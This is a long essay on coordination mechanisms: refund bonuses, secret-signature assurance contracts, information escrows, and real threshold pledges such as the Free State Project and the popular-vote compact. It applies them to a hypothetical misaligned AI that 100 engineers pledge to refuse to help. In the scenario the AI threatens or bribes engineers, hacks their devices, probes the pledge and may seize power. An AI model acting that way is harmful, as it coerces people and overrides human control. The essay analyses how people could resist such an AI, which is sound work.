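### Bonuses as a sign of confidence, and owners who won't sell

An organiser who offers a bonus loses money if the project fails, so the offer may reveal what the organiser privately expects. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) argues that entrepreneurs with strong projects will offer bonuses more often, and that investors will notice this.

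Their experiment, which the 2024 working paper of the same title describes in detail, had 168 participants, who took turns as entrepreneurs and investors. A project needed two investors, each putting in $1. A good project returned $3 to each investor, and a bad one returned nothing. An investor who kept the dollar out of a project earned a safe $1.50. Entrepreneurs knew whether their project was good, while an investor had only a one-in-four chance of being warned about a bad one. If only one investor joined, that investor got the dollar back, plus another dollar if the project carried a bonus.

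When entrepreneurs could choose whether to offer the bonus, they did so for 70 percent of good projects and 31 percent of bad ones. Investors who had received no warning put money into 79 percent of the projects with a bonus and 23 percent of those without. In a comparison group, a computer assigned the bonuses at random, so they were worth the same money but were unrelated to quality. Both investors funded good projects 45.9 percent of the time when entrepreneurs chose, against 17.5 percent when the computer did. For bad projects, the rates were similar, at 12.7 and 13.5 percent. Much of the benefit therefore came from what investors could infer from the offer.

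A sponsor who put up bonuses for a refusal pledge might reassure potential signers in the same way. The signal would be weaker if the sponsor was so rich, or so devoted to the cause, that losing the money hardly mattered.

The same three economists have also studied projects that need several property owners to agree, such as a development on adjoining plots. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* gives the results of their 2026 experiment. In each round, owners chose whether to accept an offer that would go through only if enough of them accepted, and holdouts could earn more than sellers. Offering a bonus to owners who agreed to a sale that then fell through increased the number of sales by 35 percent by the second half of the sessions, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often. This is probably the closest of the experiments to a threshold pledge, because people answer yes or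 no and holdouts do best if the others agree. However, the owners' sales were binding, and a promise to refuse work may not be.

### Objections, and how much they matter

Someone has to risk the bonus money. Cason and colleagues accept in the working paper that entrepreneurs may lack the cash or fear losing it, but reply that businesses routinely pay for offices, research and staff before they earn anything. An organiser who runs many campaigns can also use the successful ones to cover the failures. Some of the reluctance to offer bonuses may be a mistake. In their experiment, entrepreneurs with good projects earned an average of $2.39 when they offered a bonus and $1.65 when they didn't, yet they failed to offer one 30 percent of the time. The LessWrong post suggests that an outside investor or advertiser could put up the money in return for a share of what the campaign raises.

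Another worry is that bonuses attract people who hope the campaign will fail. One reader of *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* warned that some of them might sabotage it. The usual reply is that their pledges still count towards the threshold. If a campaign looks likely to fail, people pledge to get the bonus, and if enough of them do, it succeeds and they have to pay. This seems right for campaigns that collect money automatically, but it doesn't rule out sabotage, because someone who has pledged only for the bonus gains by keeping others from pledging.

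Some people, such as the neighbours of a planned rubbish dump, may oppose the project itself. In *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs*, Damle, Moti and colleagues (2019) propose letting opponents pledge towards a rival target, with the side that fills its target first winning. That would be a bad rule for a pledge against a rich AI, because the AI could fill the rival target itself.

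It is unclear whether US law would treat a contract with a refund bonus as a security. Under the Howey test, US courts treat an arrangement as a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect a profit from the efforts of others. The LessWrong post's author argued in the comments that a bonus doesn't fit, because people profit only when the project fails. A reader replied that someone betting on failure does expect a profit, and that it comes from the organiser's work in setting up the contract. Neither claimed to be a lawyer. A refusal pledge might avoid the problem if signers put in no money, but it might not if they paid deposits.

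Few people have used refund bonuses outside the laboratory. The LessWrong post's author knew of only four attempts, all tiny. One raised $300 from 20 people for the Center for Election Science, a voting-reform group. A writer who wanted $250 for a book review got nine of the ten backers he needed. Campaigns to raise $700 for house dinners and play money for a website's dark mode also failed. The author then offered a refund bonus in a campaign for $629 to build a platform for such contracts, and raised nearly three times that amount. But most of the money came in after Tabarrok promoted the campaign on his blog, so it's hard to credit the bonus. The platform, EnsureDone, launched in November 2023. According to the working paper, Próspera, a privately run city in Honduras, has also used bonuses to fund local public goods.

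Cason and colleagues think the main obstacle may be that people haven't heard of the idea, but they admit that academics could be missing some practical drawback. The tests Tabarrok cited in his August 2026 review for Marginal Revolution, *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, were still laboratory experiments. Having so little real-world evidence after 28 years is a reason for some caution.

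### A bonus for engineers who promise to refuse

Nobody seems to have tried refund bonuses on a promise to refuse work, so applying them to the 100 engineers is an extrapolation. Suppose their pledge takes effect at K = 68. Blocking the AI takes 61 refusals, so the block would still hold if seven signers broke their promises. As before, signing lowers an engineer's payoff by 1 point, and if the pledge fails, everyone helps the AI and gets 20 points. A sponsor offers each signer a bonus worth 2 points if the pledge fails.

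In case A, where helpers do worse than refusers if the AI loses, an engineer who expects the pledge to fail now gains 1 point by signing instead of losing 1. She gains 79 if exactly 67 others sign, and loses 1 if 68 or more do. So "nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium. If all the engineers sign with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is about 76 percent, and the pledge takes effect about 98 percent of the time. The villagers did much worse because staying out of a successful contract saved each of them $12.25, most of what the paving was worth.

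In case B, an engineer who stays out of a successful pledge can help the AI, keep the AI's advance and get 105 points, while the signers get 99. If signers always kept their word, the bonus would still work fairly well. Each engineer would have about a 72 percent chance of signing, and the pledge would take effect about 83 percent of the time.

But the bonus gives signers no reason to keep their word. An engineer in case B who means to help the AI regardless can sign, collect the bonus if the pledge fails, and break her promise if it succeeds. With a bonus of 2 points, she can expect to gain from this whenever she thinks failure is more likely than success. Kickstarter can charge a bonus-seeker's card if the campaign succeeds, but an organiser has no similar way to make signers refuse to work. The pledge can tolerate only seven such signers, so a generous bonus could fill the list and leave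 it unreliable.

The comparison with deposit insurance also weakens. An insurer can stop a bank run because depositors expect the insurer to remain solvent if the bank fails. A refusal pledge fails just when the AI looks likely to win, and an AI that wins might seize the sponsor's money or make money useless. Suppose an engineer thinks the bonus has only a 1 in 10 chance of being worth anything to her when she receives it. A bonus of 2 points is then worth 0.2 points to her, which is less than the 1 point she loses by signing, so she would need a bonus of more than 10 points.

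The sponsor can improve those odds by putting the money in escrow before anyone signs, with a third party who must pay it out if the pledge fails. An early deadline would also help, because signers could spend the bonus while the AI was still far from winning. Food, medicine or somewhere safe to live might hold its value better than cash, although it's hard to know what would still be useful after an AI takeover.

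Signers may also want compensation for the risk of exposure. If there is a 25 percent chance that a failed pledge leaks, and the AI then leaves signers with 0 points instead of 20, an engineer who signs loses another 5 points on average. The bonus would have to be worth more than 6 points to her, even if she were certain to receive it.

The sponsor owes the most if the pledge falls one signature short, when 67 people are due a bonus. The total is 134 points at 2 points each, or 670 at 10 points each. Both are small beside the 8,000 points that the engineers would gain between them if all 100 refused instead of all helping. If a point is worth $1,000, the sponsor would have to set aside between $134,000 and $670,000. Paying only the first 40 signers would be cheaper, but the forty-first person would be offered no bonus for signing, and the pledge could stall at 40. Cason and colleagues point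 out the same flaw in their designs that paid only the first five contributors. Paying everyone who signs in the first week would probably be safer.

It's less clear who would pay the bonuses. Tabarrok's organiser collects S from each signer when the contract succeeds, but a successful refusal pledge produces no revenue, so an outside investor would get no return. Spreading the risk over many pledges wouldn't help much, because pledges against the same AI would tend to fail together. The sponsor would have to be someone who wants the AI blocked for reasons other than profit.

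A government could afford to fund the bonuses, but might be tempted by the kind of offer Shulman imagined an AI making to countries. The company that built the AI could easily reach the engineers, but they might doubt that it still controlled its own accounts. A foundation that deposited the money early with several independent escrow agents seems the most plausible candidate. The agents would still need to know whom to pay, though, and if the pledge failed, the AI could use their payment records to identify the people who had signed.

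## Keeping signatures secret until enough people have signed

A refund leaves the backers of a failed Kickstarter campaign no worse off, but it doesn't protect an engineer who publicly signed a failed pledge, because the AI can still punish her for signing. Matthew Cashman of MIT's Sloan School of Management makes this point about dissenters and whistleblowers in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026). He proposes collecting signatures privately and publishing them only once there are enough to protect the signers. He has employers, universities and hostile publics in mind, so applying his work to a misaligned AI is an extrapolation.

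### How an open letter gets stuck

Cashman imagines a letter criticising an employer's policy. One person has signed it and doesn't mind being the only name. Four colleagues agree with the letter, but each will sign only if it has enough names, counting their own. One needs at least two names, another needs three, and the remaining two need five each. The colleague who needs two signs, then the one who needs three. The letter then stops at three names, because either of the last two would be only the fourth, even though all five would be safe if both signed.

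If someone collects the fourth and fifth signatures privately and publishes them together, the letter goes straight from three names to five. A sixth colleague, who will sign only if there are six names including their own, can then sign openly. Secrecy is therefore needed only to get from three names to five.

Agreeing to sign at noon doesn't work as well, because one of the two might back out and leave the other exposed. Cashman proves that if anyone might fail to follow through, no purely public method can collect the missing signatures and still guarantee everyone's safety, so somebody has to hold them secretly before publishing them.

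### The contract, step by step

Cashman calls his proposal a Social Assurance Contract. The organiser first sets the exact statement, who may sign it, how many signatures it needs and the deadline. Anyone eligible who agrees gives an administrator signed permission to publish the statement under her name. The administrator checks that she is eligible and hasn't already signed, and keeps her name secret. If enough people have signed by the deadline, the administrator publishes all the names together. Otherwise the administrator destroys the list without publishing any names.

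An open letter is complete once it is published, but a pledge to refuse work is harder because the signers still have to refuse after their names come out. Cashman acknowledges this difference when discussing a promise to join a later strike.

The administrator may not even need to publish names. Cashman also describes a "credible poll", in which the administrator verifies the signatures but announces only how many there are. Engineers in case A, who will refuse if they are confident that enough others will, might need only a trustworthy announcement that 75 of the 100 intend to refuse. But a poll doesn't let anyone check afterwards whether particular people kept their word, so it would help little in case B, where an engineer gains by breaking hers.

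Some experimental evidence suggests that conditional secrecy makes people more willing to take a position. Cashman describes a 2026 experiment by Luca Braghieri, Leonardo Bursztyn and Jan Fasnacht, in which 298 Berkeley undergraduates voted on whether transgender women should compete in women's college sports. Linking votes to names roughly halved the votes for excluding them, the socially controversial position, and led more students to abstain. Other students could choose what share of voters had to agree with them before their own vote became public, and they voted much as students did in private. However, the students risked disapproval on campus, which is much milder than what a hostile AI might do.

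### How much secrecy helps

Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, asks when people would join a secret contract but not an open one. In his model, a committed core takes part whatever happens, and everyone else decides at the same time whether to join. Let y be the share of the population that signs. A person who joins gets:

open signing: e − h(y)

secret contract: e − h(y) − k if y reaches the threshold, and −k if it doesn't

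Here e is the value to her of having her name on the statement, and h(y) is the harm she expects from being named in a group of that size. The term k is the extra trouble of signing secretly, such as proving her identity and checking that the administrator is reliable.

People also have slightly different impressions of how favourable conditions are, such as how much support exists. Cashman shows that when these impressions are nearly accurate, people join if conditions are better than some cutoff and otherwise stay out. Somebody at the cutoff can't tell whether her colleagues are slightly more or less optimistic than she is. She therefore treats every level of turnout among them, from none to all, as equally likely, and joins if doing so would benefit her on average.

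In Cashman's numerical example, conditions run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). As they improve, the core grows from 10 to 70 percent of the population, and the total number who could join grows from 20 to 100 percent. The threshold is 60 percent, e is 0.4, k is 0.02, and the harm from being named equals the share of the population that hasn't signed. People sign openly when conditions are above 0.643, and sign the secret contract when conditions are above 0.618. If all conditions were equally likely, the contract would raise the chance that people join from about 36 percent to about 38 percent. Cashman chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so this small gain isn't an estimate for a real case.

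The formula behind the comparison is:

advantage of secrecy = w × (average harm below the threshold − average harm above it) − k / (1 − w)

where w is the share of people outside the core who must sign for the contract to reach its threshold. The part before the minus sign reflects the danger of appearing on a short list, which the contract removes. The rest is the signing cost, which counts for more than k because people pay it even when the contract fails and they get nothing in return.

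At 0.643, where open signing just breaks even, w is one half. The average harm is 0.457 below the threshold and 0.343 above it, so avoiding short lists is worth about 0.057. The signing cost, k = 0.02, reduces this by 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, leaving the contract with an advantage of 0.017. If k were above about 0.029, people would be more willing to sign openly than to use the contract.

### What has to be true for it to work

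The committed core must be able to reach the threshold alone when conditions are good enough. In the example, it can do this when conditions are above 0.83. People who see signs of such conditions will sign even if they expect nobody else outside the core to join. That gives slightly less optimistic people a reason to sign too, and so on down to the cutoff. Without such a core, everyone can stay out because they expect everyone else to. For the engineers, there must be plausible circumstances in which 61 of them would sign whatever their colleagues did. This is a demanding condition, but if it holds, the contract can also help in circumstances where only 40 or 50 would sign regardless of the others.

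Signing must also become safer as more people sign. Punishing many employees takes up managers' time and attracts attention, so each member of a large group may be safer than a lone critic. Cashman warns, however, that an employer may be able to punish each additional person just as easily. An AI that can write a thousand personal threats as easily as one is probably closer to that exception. In the engineers' example, additional refusals might offer hardly any protection until the 61st, which stops the AI from winning.

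Finally, the threshold must be high enough to protect the people who sign. Cashman's 60 percent is barely high enough, because the harm at that level is 0.4, exactly what signing is worth. A threshold of 40 engineers would be dangerous, because it would give the AI a list of 40 opponents who couldn't stop it.

The contract leaves people worse off only when these conditions fail in certain ways. If larger groups are no safer, people lose k / (1 − w) by using it. If the core has already reached the threshold, they lose k, because the names would have become public anyway. They also lose k if the administrator publishes failed lists, because the contract then works like an open letter but takes more administration.

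### Dishonest administrators and signers who recant

A supposed administrator might be collecting names for the other side. In Cashman's model, a false administrator passes every name to the opposition and never publishes the list. A person should sign only if her confidence that the administrator is honest is above:

minimum trust = (h + k) / (h + k + g)

Here h is the harm she suffers if she is exposed alongside only the core, k is the signing cost as before, and g is her average gain from signing with an honest administrator, after subtracting k.

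In Cashman's numerical example, with conditions at 0.643, h is 0.514 and g is about 0.009, so the minimum is 98.4 percent. A 2 percent chance of fraud would therefore eliminate the contract's advantage over open signing.

The engineers could sign with less trust in the administrator, because they have more to gain. One engineer in case A thinks each colleague has a 60 percent chance of signing a pledge that needs 61 signatures. On the earlier figures, her average net gain from signing is about 5.5 points. If she would lose 20 points by being exposed, she needs to be at least 79 percent sure that the administrator is honest. If the AI would punish her severely enough that she would lose 100 points, she needs to be 95 percent sure.

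Cashman also considers infiltrators, who sign in bad faith and repudiate the statement as soon as it is published. Checking identities doesn't keep them out, because they are eligible to sign. If the signers need R people to stand firm, and at most z might recant, the threshold should be R + z. The 100 engineers need 61 refusals, so a pledge that might contain up to ten infiltrators should require 71 signatures.

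When the organiser can only estimate what fraction f of the signers might recant, and trusts a core of b people completely, the formula becomes:

threshold = b + (R − b) / (1 − f)

Suppose 20 of the engineers can be relied on not to recant, and up to a fifth of the other signers might. To keep the necessary 61 signers, the threshold should be 20 + 41 / 0.8, or about 71. At most 10 of the other 51 signers can then drop out, which leaves 61. If up to half of the others might recant, even 100 signatures would be too few, because 40 of the other 80 signers could leave and only 60 people would remain.

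These formulas are useful only if someone can put a limit on the number of infiltrators. Cashman takes that limit as given and doesn't model how many people would choose to infiltrate. An AI could also bribe sincere signers to recant. These signers may be tempting targets, because in Cashman's model the extra people a secret contract brings in are those with the most to lose or the least to gain from speaking out.

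### Hiding the names is easier than hiding the attempt

Cashman distinguishes failure privacy, where nobody learns who signed a failed contract, from attempt privacy, where the people who could punish the signers never learn that there was a contract. A website that shows a running total but no names provides only failure privacy.

A public signature count can weaken a pledge meant to prevent a defection cascade. Suppose an engineer will refuse to help the AI only if she thinks the chance of blocking it is at least 2/3. She puts that chance at 70 percent, then sees the counter stuck at 45 of the 61 signatures needed. If she thinks pledges stall like this in 50 percent of workforces that would hold together and 60 percent of those that wouldn't, the stalled counter lowers her estimate to 66 percent. This is just below 2/3, so she switches to helping the AI.

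The counter gave her only weak evidence and no names. But colleagues who were as close to defecting as she was will also switch, so a pledge meant to keep the engineers united could start the cascade of defections.

A counter that climbs quickly would encourage more people to sign, much as announcing early donations increased giving in List and Lucking-Reiley's fundraising letters. An organiser who is confident of success might therefore want a public count, but one who isn't should probably hide it, since failed campaigns tend to stall early, as Kickstarter's do.

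Even when the count is hidden, Cashman points out, people who were invited can work out after the deadline that the contract failed, because no list has appeared. This matters little in his model, where the danger comes from an outside audience, but in the engineers' case the people invited are also the people whose confidence has to hold. The organiser could set no deadline, so that the pledge never visibly fails, but the engineers would still become more doubtful as the months passed. It may be safer to sound out a small, trusted group first and invite everyone else only if many of that group are willing to sign.

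### Escrows people have already built

The idea of holding sensitive information until others come forward is older than Cashman's contract. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed it for reports of sexual harassment. Victims are often reluctant to make the first accusation, because the accused will attack their credibility and they can't know whether anyone else will support them. Under the proposal, a victim files her complaint with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only after receiving a set number of complaints about the same person.

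Escrow also makes the complaints more believable. Somebody who files doesn't know whether she is the first, so several people who describe the same behaviour are unlikely to be copying each other. But some complaints will stay in escrow for ever, including some that victims would otherwise have made openly. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let people go ahead alone at any time. An engineer could likewise keep the right to refuse publicly even if the pledge failed.

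Callisto, an American non-profit, built a system of this kind for survivors of sexual assault on university campuses. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), a survivor enters something that identifies the assailant, such as a social media account. If another survivor enters the same details, a lawyer or similar adviser contacts each of them separately, and they decide whether to meet or take action. Encryption prevents even Callisto's engineers from reading the records.

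Callisto reported that 15 percent of the records entered for matching in the 2017–18 school year found a match. A match took only two people, but many survivors may have had no fellow victim using the system. Callisto found that survivors who visited its website were six times more likely to report an assault than other survivors, but people who look for such a website may already be more inclined to report. By the end of the 2021–22 school year, it had offered its tools to more than half a million students on 38 campuses, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. In October 2023 it opened the system to anyone in the United States with a university email address. At one point, a funding crisis led Callisto to stop accepting new accounts.

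Arrieta and Crivellini Eger also report that assailants often enter their own details into the matching system. Callisto's advisers therefore check every report before they put users in touch with each other. An AI could similarly probe a refusal pledge by getting an engineer to sign and seeing what the administrator revealed. It would learn less if the administrator never disclosed how many people had signed.

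Spartacus.app comes closer to a threshold pledge, because its users promise to act and it reveals their names only when a campaign reaches its goal. Its funding proposal, *an online platform to solve collective action and coordination problems*, gives the example of a software engineer at an AI company who thinks its next release is dangerous and wants to find colleagues who will say so with him. The site shows how many people have joined, so others can see that a campaign is under way even while the names are hidden. Its developers list fake accounts and "honeypot" campaigns, set up to trap the people who join, among the threats to the site.

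The project received $34,000 in February 2024 and launched a first version that June, but few people have used it successfully. Its founder, Jordan Braunstein, wrote in 2026 that small trials had rarely reached their thresholds. Unions and non-profits were reluctant to be the first to rely on an unknown platform, and the most valuable opportunities often passed before anyone could organise a campaign. Two engineers had left, and the project had enough money for eight to ten weeks. Braunstein now wants to focus on AI safety, and nine organisations have said they will try the platform if it finds funding. A proposed pledge among AI researchers would also keep signatures secret.

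Braunstein's experience suggests that getting people to trust and use such a system may be harder than building it. Cashman describes a design that requires less trust. Each signer encrypts her signature on her own device and attaches a mathematical proof that she is eligible and has signed only once. Several independent trustees each hold part of the key, and a set number of them, say three out of five, must cooperate to open the list. If the contract fails, they erase their parts. Others have built similar prototypes, including a secret petition and several escrows for allegations, but the complete design still needs to be built and audited.

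### Whether an AI could break in anyway

There are probably easier ways to expose signatures than breaking the encryption. Cashman lists several, including compromised phones and laptops, badly stored keys, faulty software, and records of who sent a message and when. An AI that controls an engineer's laptop can see her signature before it is encrypted. If the AI runs on her employer's systems, it may not have to break in.

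It would be even easier for the AI to learn that a pledge exists. Suppose it has only a 5 percent chance of getting into any one engineer's phone. If the organiser sends invitations to all 100 engineers, the chance that the AI sees at least one is more than 99 percent. Attempt privacy (hiding that a pledge exists) therefore looks close to hopeless for any large campaign run over ordinary devices.

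Dividing the key among trustees could better protect the list of signers, but it helps less than it seems to. Suppose there are five trustees and the AI needs three parts of the key. If it has a 30 percent chance of breaking into each trustee's computer, independently of the others, it has about a 16 percent chance of getting three parts. If all five use the same software with the same flaw, the chance rises to 30 percent. The AI could also copy the encrypted signatures and wait until it can steal the keys or break the encryption. Cashman similarly advises against putting signatures on a public blockchain, because nobody can delete them later. Destroying the list after a failed pledge protects the signers only if nobody has already copied it.

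The engineers can accept some risk of a leak. By the earlier calculation, an engineer who would lose 20 points from exposure can accept about a 1 in 5 chance that the AI gets the list. If she would lose 100 points, she can accept about 1 in 20. A careful organiser might keep the risk to 1 in 5 while the AI is still fairly weak, but keeping it to 1 in 20 seems doubtful against an AI that is much better at breaking into computers than the trustees are at protecting them.

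Alternatively, the organiser could keep no list and publicly call on everyone to refuse on a certain morning, so the AI would have no signatures to steal. Cashman finds that such a call can be fairly safe if many more people intend to act than are needed. Suppose 70 engineers plan to refuse and each has a 90 percent chance of going through with it. An engineer who does refuse faces about a 15 percent chance that the total falls short of 61. If 80 plan to refuse, that chance drops below 1 in 10,000. But these figures assume that people back out independently, and a threat sent to all of them the night before could make many back out at once.

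The engineers could also sign on paper. A lawyer could meet them one at a time, away from phones and cameras, keep the signatures in sealed envelopes, and burn the envelopes if fewer than 61 people signed. The AI could then learn who had signed only by finding the envelopes or persuading someone to talk. But the lawyer would have to approach perhaps 100 people in person, and any one of them could tell the AI about the pledge.

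## What happened when people pledged to act, or refused as a group

Even if an organiser gathers enough signatures without a leak, the engineers still have to do what they promised. There is much less evidence about pledges to act than about pledges of money on Kickstarter. The best-documented cases also differ so much that they can only suggest where such pledges fail, not how often.

### Why conduct is harder to promise than money

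A Kickstarter backer decides once, and the site charges the backer's card if the project reaches its funding goal. Nobody can collect an engineer's refusal in advance, so she has to refuse every day after the pledge takes effect, for as long as the AI needs help.

A pledge can fail over time even if each signer is unlikely to give in on any given day. Suppose 75 engineers have signed, the other 25 help the AI, and blocking it takes 61 refusals. If each signer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in each day, and nobody who gives in comes back, the expected number still refusing falls below 61 after about 207 days. If the chance is 1 in 100, it takes about three weeks. The fall would probably be faster in practice, because one defection can prompt others.

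Breaches can also be hard to see. An organiser can spot a missed payment in the accounts, but may not notice if an engineer stands on a picket line all day and answers the AI's questions from home at night. A promise is easier to check if it requires a single public act, such as moving house or casting a vote.

### The 20,000 people who promised to move to New Hampshire

In 2001 Jason Sorens, a graduate student at Yale, proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to one small state, enough to change its politics. People who signed up to his Free State Project promised to move within five years of it reaching 20,000 signatures. In 2003 the early signers chose New Hampshire. A libertarian who moved there alone would have achieved little, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, praised the 20,000-signature condition as a way round the "no, you go first" problem.

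The organisers hoped to reach their target by 2006, but they had only 10,000 signatures by early 2010, according to Reason's *The Free State Project Gets Halfway There*. They announced the 20,000th signature on 3 February 2016. By then almost 2,000 participants had moved, according to the Free State Project (2016). The five years ended in February 2021. In March 2026 the Concord Monitor reported the organisation's latest estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 people had moved since the project began.

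That is 30 to 50 percent of 20,000, but the share of signers who kept their promise may well be lower. Some signers moved early, so about 18,000 still had a promise to keep when the target was met. Between 4,000 and 8,000 people have arrived since. Even if all of them had signed before February 2016, only 22 to 44 percent of the outstanding promises have been kept, some of them late. The estimate probably also includes people who joined the project after 2016.

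Nobody seems to have kept a reliable count of the migrants. Kitch (2021), in *When it began, ‘I had no idea what it would look like’*, wrote eight months after the deadline that there was no precise tally and that the number had fallen short of the target. Kitch also reports that the project counted 5,223 arrivals in 2016, but the project itself announced almost 2,000 that year, and Sorens gave the same figure.

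The long wait may explain some of the broken promises. Half the signers had joined at least six years before the project called on them to move, and in that time people marry, change jobs or lose interest. But a pledge with a much shorter wait did about as well. According to Reason's *Free State Update*, in 2008 the project recruited 1,000 people who agreed to move within two years, whether or not the main drive had reached 20,000. By the Free State Project's own account, that campaign brought just over 400 people to New Hampshire. Neither pledge penalized people who didn't move.

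The project has still had some influence. The Concord Monitor counted at least half a dozen people affiliated with it in the state legislature, including the Republican majority leader of the lower house. Every person who moves adds something to a political migration, whereas the engineers' refusal achieves nothing unless at least 61 of the 100 refuse. If all 100 signed a pledge but only half kept their word, the refusal would fail. At least 61 percent of signers must follow through if everybody signs, and a larger share if some don't.

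Engineers might keep a pledge at a higher or lower rate than 22 to 44 percent. Moving to another state disrupts a whole family's life, and refusing a task may not, but nobody was threatening or bribing the Free Staters to stay at home.

### An agreement among states that locks its members in before an election

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a threshold pledge among American states. A candidate needs a majority of the 538 electoral votes to become president, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins it, so a candidate can win the presidency with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent. Members of the compact promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote instead. The promise takes effect only when the members together have 270 electoral votes, enough to decide the election.

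The National Popular Vote compact can govern a presidential election only if it is in effect in states with at least 270 electoral votes by 20 July of that year. Maryland joined first, in 2007. The members had 196 electoral votes by October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative*. Virginia's governor signed the latest enactment on 13 April 2026 (Lopez 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*). The 18 member states and the District of Columbia now have 222 votes, 48 short of the threshold, according to *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, published by National Popular Vote, the group that campaigns for the compact.

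Joining the compact doesn't change how a state votes until enough others have joined, but the compact has still been short of its threshold for 19 years. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2019 that every member so far leaned Democratic. An assurance contract can reassure states that want the change and don't want to go first, but it does nothing to persuade states that prefer the present system. National Popular Vote's suggested route to 270 electoral votes includes five closely contested states, among them Pennsylvania and Michigan. Candidates now concentrate their campaigns on such states, so these states may be among those with the most to lose.

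The withdrawal rule in the Vermont General Assembly's text of the *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* is unusually well thought out. A state may leave at any time, but a withdrawal made in the last six months of a president's term does not take effect until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. This binds members from 20 July to 20 January, when they would be most tempted to leave. A refusal pledge could similarly let engineers withdraw their signatures until a fixed date and hold them to the pledge after that.

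Some critics doubt that the lock would hold. John Samples of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggested that a state could withdraw once it knew the election result. National Popular Vote's *9.25 Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact between Election Day* gives five reasons why this would fail. One is a 2022 federal law that requires states to appoint their electors under laws enacted before election day. Another is the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts. Courts treat agreements between states as contracts and have held states to their exit terms. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that a state could not change the terms of a compact on placing children in care on its own.

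The group is defending its own proposal, but its case against a switch after the election looks strong, though its case is weaker for the months before. If a state legislature disliked the opinion polls in September and repealed the compact then, it would have changed its law before election day, so the 2022 law would not stop it. The other members would have to rely mainly on the contract argument.

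The Congressional Research Service cites Edward Foley, who argued in 2019 that opponents would probably challenge the compact in court for lacking the approval of Congress, and might win. National Popular Vote disputes that approval is needed. No court has had to settle the matter, because the compact has never taken effect.

No member has left the compact so far. Opponents had introduced repeal bills in six member states by 2019, but none passed, and Colorado's voters chose to stay in the compact in 2020. Members haven't yet had to give their electoral votes to a candidate their own voters rejected. When they do, they will have to act in public and only once every four years, which should make the commitment easier to keep. An engineer who has promised to refuse would have to keep her promise in private and more often.

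### Refusing to pay ransoms

Ransoms create much the same temptation as case B, in which an engineer gains by helping the AI whatever she expects the others to do. Families as a group would be safer if nobody paid kidnappers, since there would be no money in kidnapping. But a family whose son is already missing wants to pay. Paying can do great harm to others. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, cite an estimate that each concession to terrorists who take hostages leads to two or three more abductions.

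Governments have tried a joint pledge against ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In November 2023 the members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group, agreed that institutions under their national governments should not pay. Their *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023) also strongly discourages everyone else from paying. According to Cybersecurity Dive, all 50 members (48 countries, the European Union and Interpol) endorsed the pledge.

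The pledge had no threshold and required fairly little. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that in the United States the pledge covers only the federal government, not states, cities or private companies, and that it lets governments pay in an emergency. The head of Singapore's cybersecurity agency called it "not a prohibition", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. US officials had considered banning payments outright but decided against it.

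There seems to be no official or scholarly estimate of the pledge's effect. A fall in worldwide ransom payments wouldn't be enough to show that the pledge worked, because most potential victims never made it. Victims who pay also have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

Italy went further and used the law to stop families from paying ransoms. Criminal gangs, above all the Calabrian mafia, the 'Ndrangheta, kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s. Some magistrates froze the bank accounts of victims' relatives, and a law of March 1991 made such freezes compulsory.

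Kidnapping nearly disappeared, but most of the fall came before the 1991 law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, count 511 kidnappings in Italy from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, about ten a year. Even if all 102 had happened before 1991, the rate would have been only 17 a year. They call the law in itself "a weak explanatory factor". They give more weight to tougher policing and to pressure from voters and television, which made kidnappings politically unbearable for the government. In one case, armed officers killed all four members of a gang before a planned abduction. The gangs could also make money more safely from drugs.

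Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms continued after 1991. Some of the money may have come from the state, through secret payments to intermediaries, while its spokesmen were saying such dealings were forbidden. Families who felt betrayed by a freeze looked for other ways to pay. Detotto and colleagues write that these families could ask a friend to collect the money in secret, or avoid reporting the kidnapping at all.

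Vannini, Detotto and McCannon view the policy more favourably. In *Ransom Kidnapping*, they conclude that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though they warn that it may also affect how long victims are held and how many die.

The evidence on how long victims are held comes from Sardinia, where Detotto and colleagues studied 134 kidnappings between 1960 and 2010 that the victims survived. Their first test found no clear effect of the compulsory freeze, but after they allowed for a decades-long trend towards longer kidnappings, the freeze was associated with shorter ones. They also argue that it encouraged "express" kidnappings of four days or less, which are over before anybody can freeze an account. This evidence is thin, because only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings happened under the new rule and the reported effect on express kidnappings is practically zero.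 The argument about express kidnappings rests instead on the pattern among those few cases, which were mostly either very short or very long.

Paying didn't reliably end a kidnapping either. The family of Cesare Casella, who was kidnapped in Pavia in January 1988, paid a billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded more. Casella was held for 743 days, until he freed himself from the stake his captors had tied him to. An AI that makes threats might likewise follow each act of help with a demand for another.

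A rule like the Italian one would take away the engineers' means of helping the AI, for instance by revoking their access to the servers it needs repaired. They would need less willpower than they would to keep a pledge. But an engineer whose child the AI had threatened would probably look for a way round the rule, as the Italian families did.

### The law firms that split

In 2025 the Trump administration put pressure on big American law firms and on news organisations at the Pentagon. Neither group had a formal contract binding its members to act together. Some of the law firms settled and others fought, while nearly all the major news organisations refused to comply.

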